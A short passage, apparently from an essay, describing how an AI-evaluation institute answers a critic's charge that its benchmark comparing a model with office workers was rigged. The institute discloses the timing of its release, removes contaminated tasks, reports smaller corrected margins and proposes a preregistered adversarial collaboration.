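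The institute replies the same afternoon: "You're right about the date. We chose it because of the hearing, and our report should have said so. We also found that the answers to 30 of the 200 tasks were online before the test, so we have removed those tasks. The model's lead falls from 12 points to 7 with three attempts at each task, and to 1 with a single attempt. The correction is at the top of the report. Two of our four authors have signed a letter calling for slower AI development, but nobody here has called for a ban. If you think we rigged any of the remaining tasks, which ones?"

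Graham answers that the tasks are all spreadsheets and email, which is not what most office workers do all day. The objection is reasonable, and the institute can now test it. Graham offers to send 50 tasks of his own, but the institute asks for 200, because with 50 tasks luck alone would typically move the lead by about 10 points. It promises that if the workers win by 10 points or more on his tasks, with one attempt each, it will say on the first page that its result doesn't extend to those jobs. If the model and the workers were equal, luck would produce a workers' win that large only about one time in forty. The institute then asks Graham what result would make him withdraw the word "rigged".

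If he names a test, the two sides can begin an adversarial collaboration, and they should publish the terms before anyone runs the test. If he replies that the institute would fudge that test too, the institute can offer once to let someone he trusts do the scoring. If he says he doesn't need a test to know what these people are like, the institute should post a last message that gives the corrected numbers and the terms of the offer, and says that the offer stays open.
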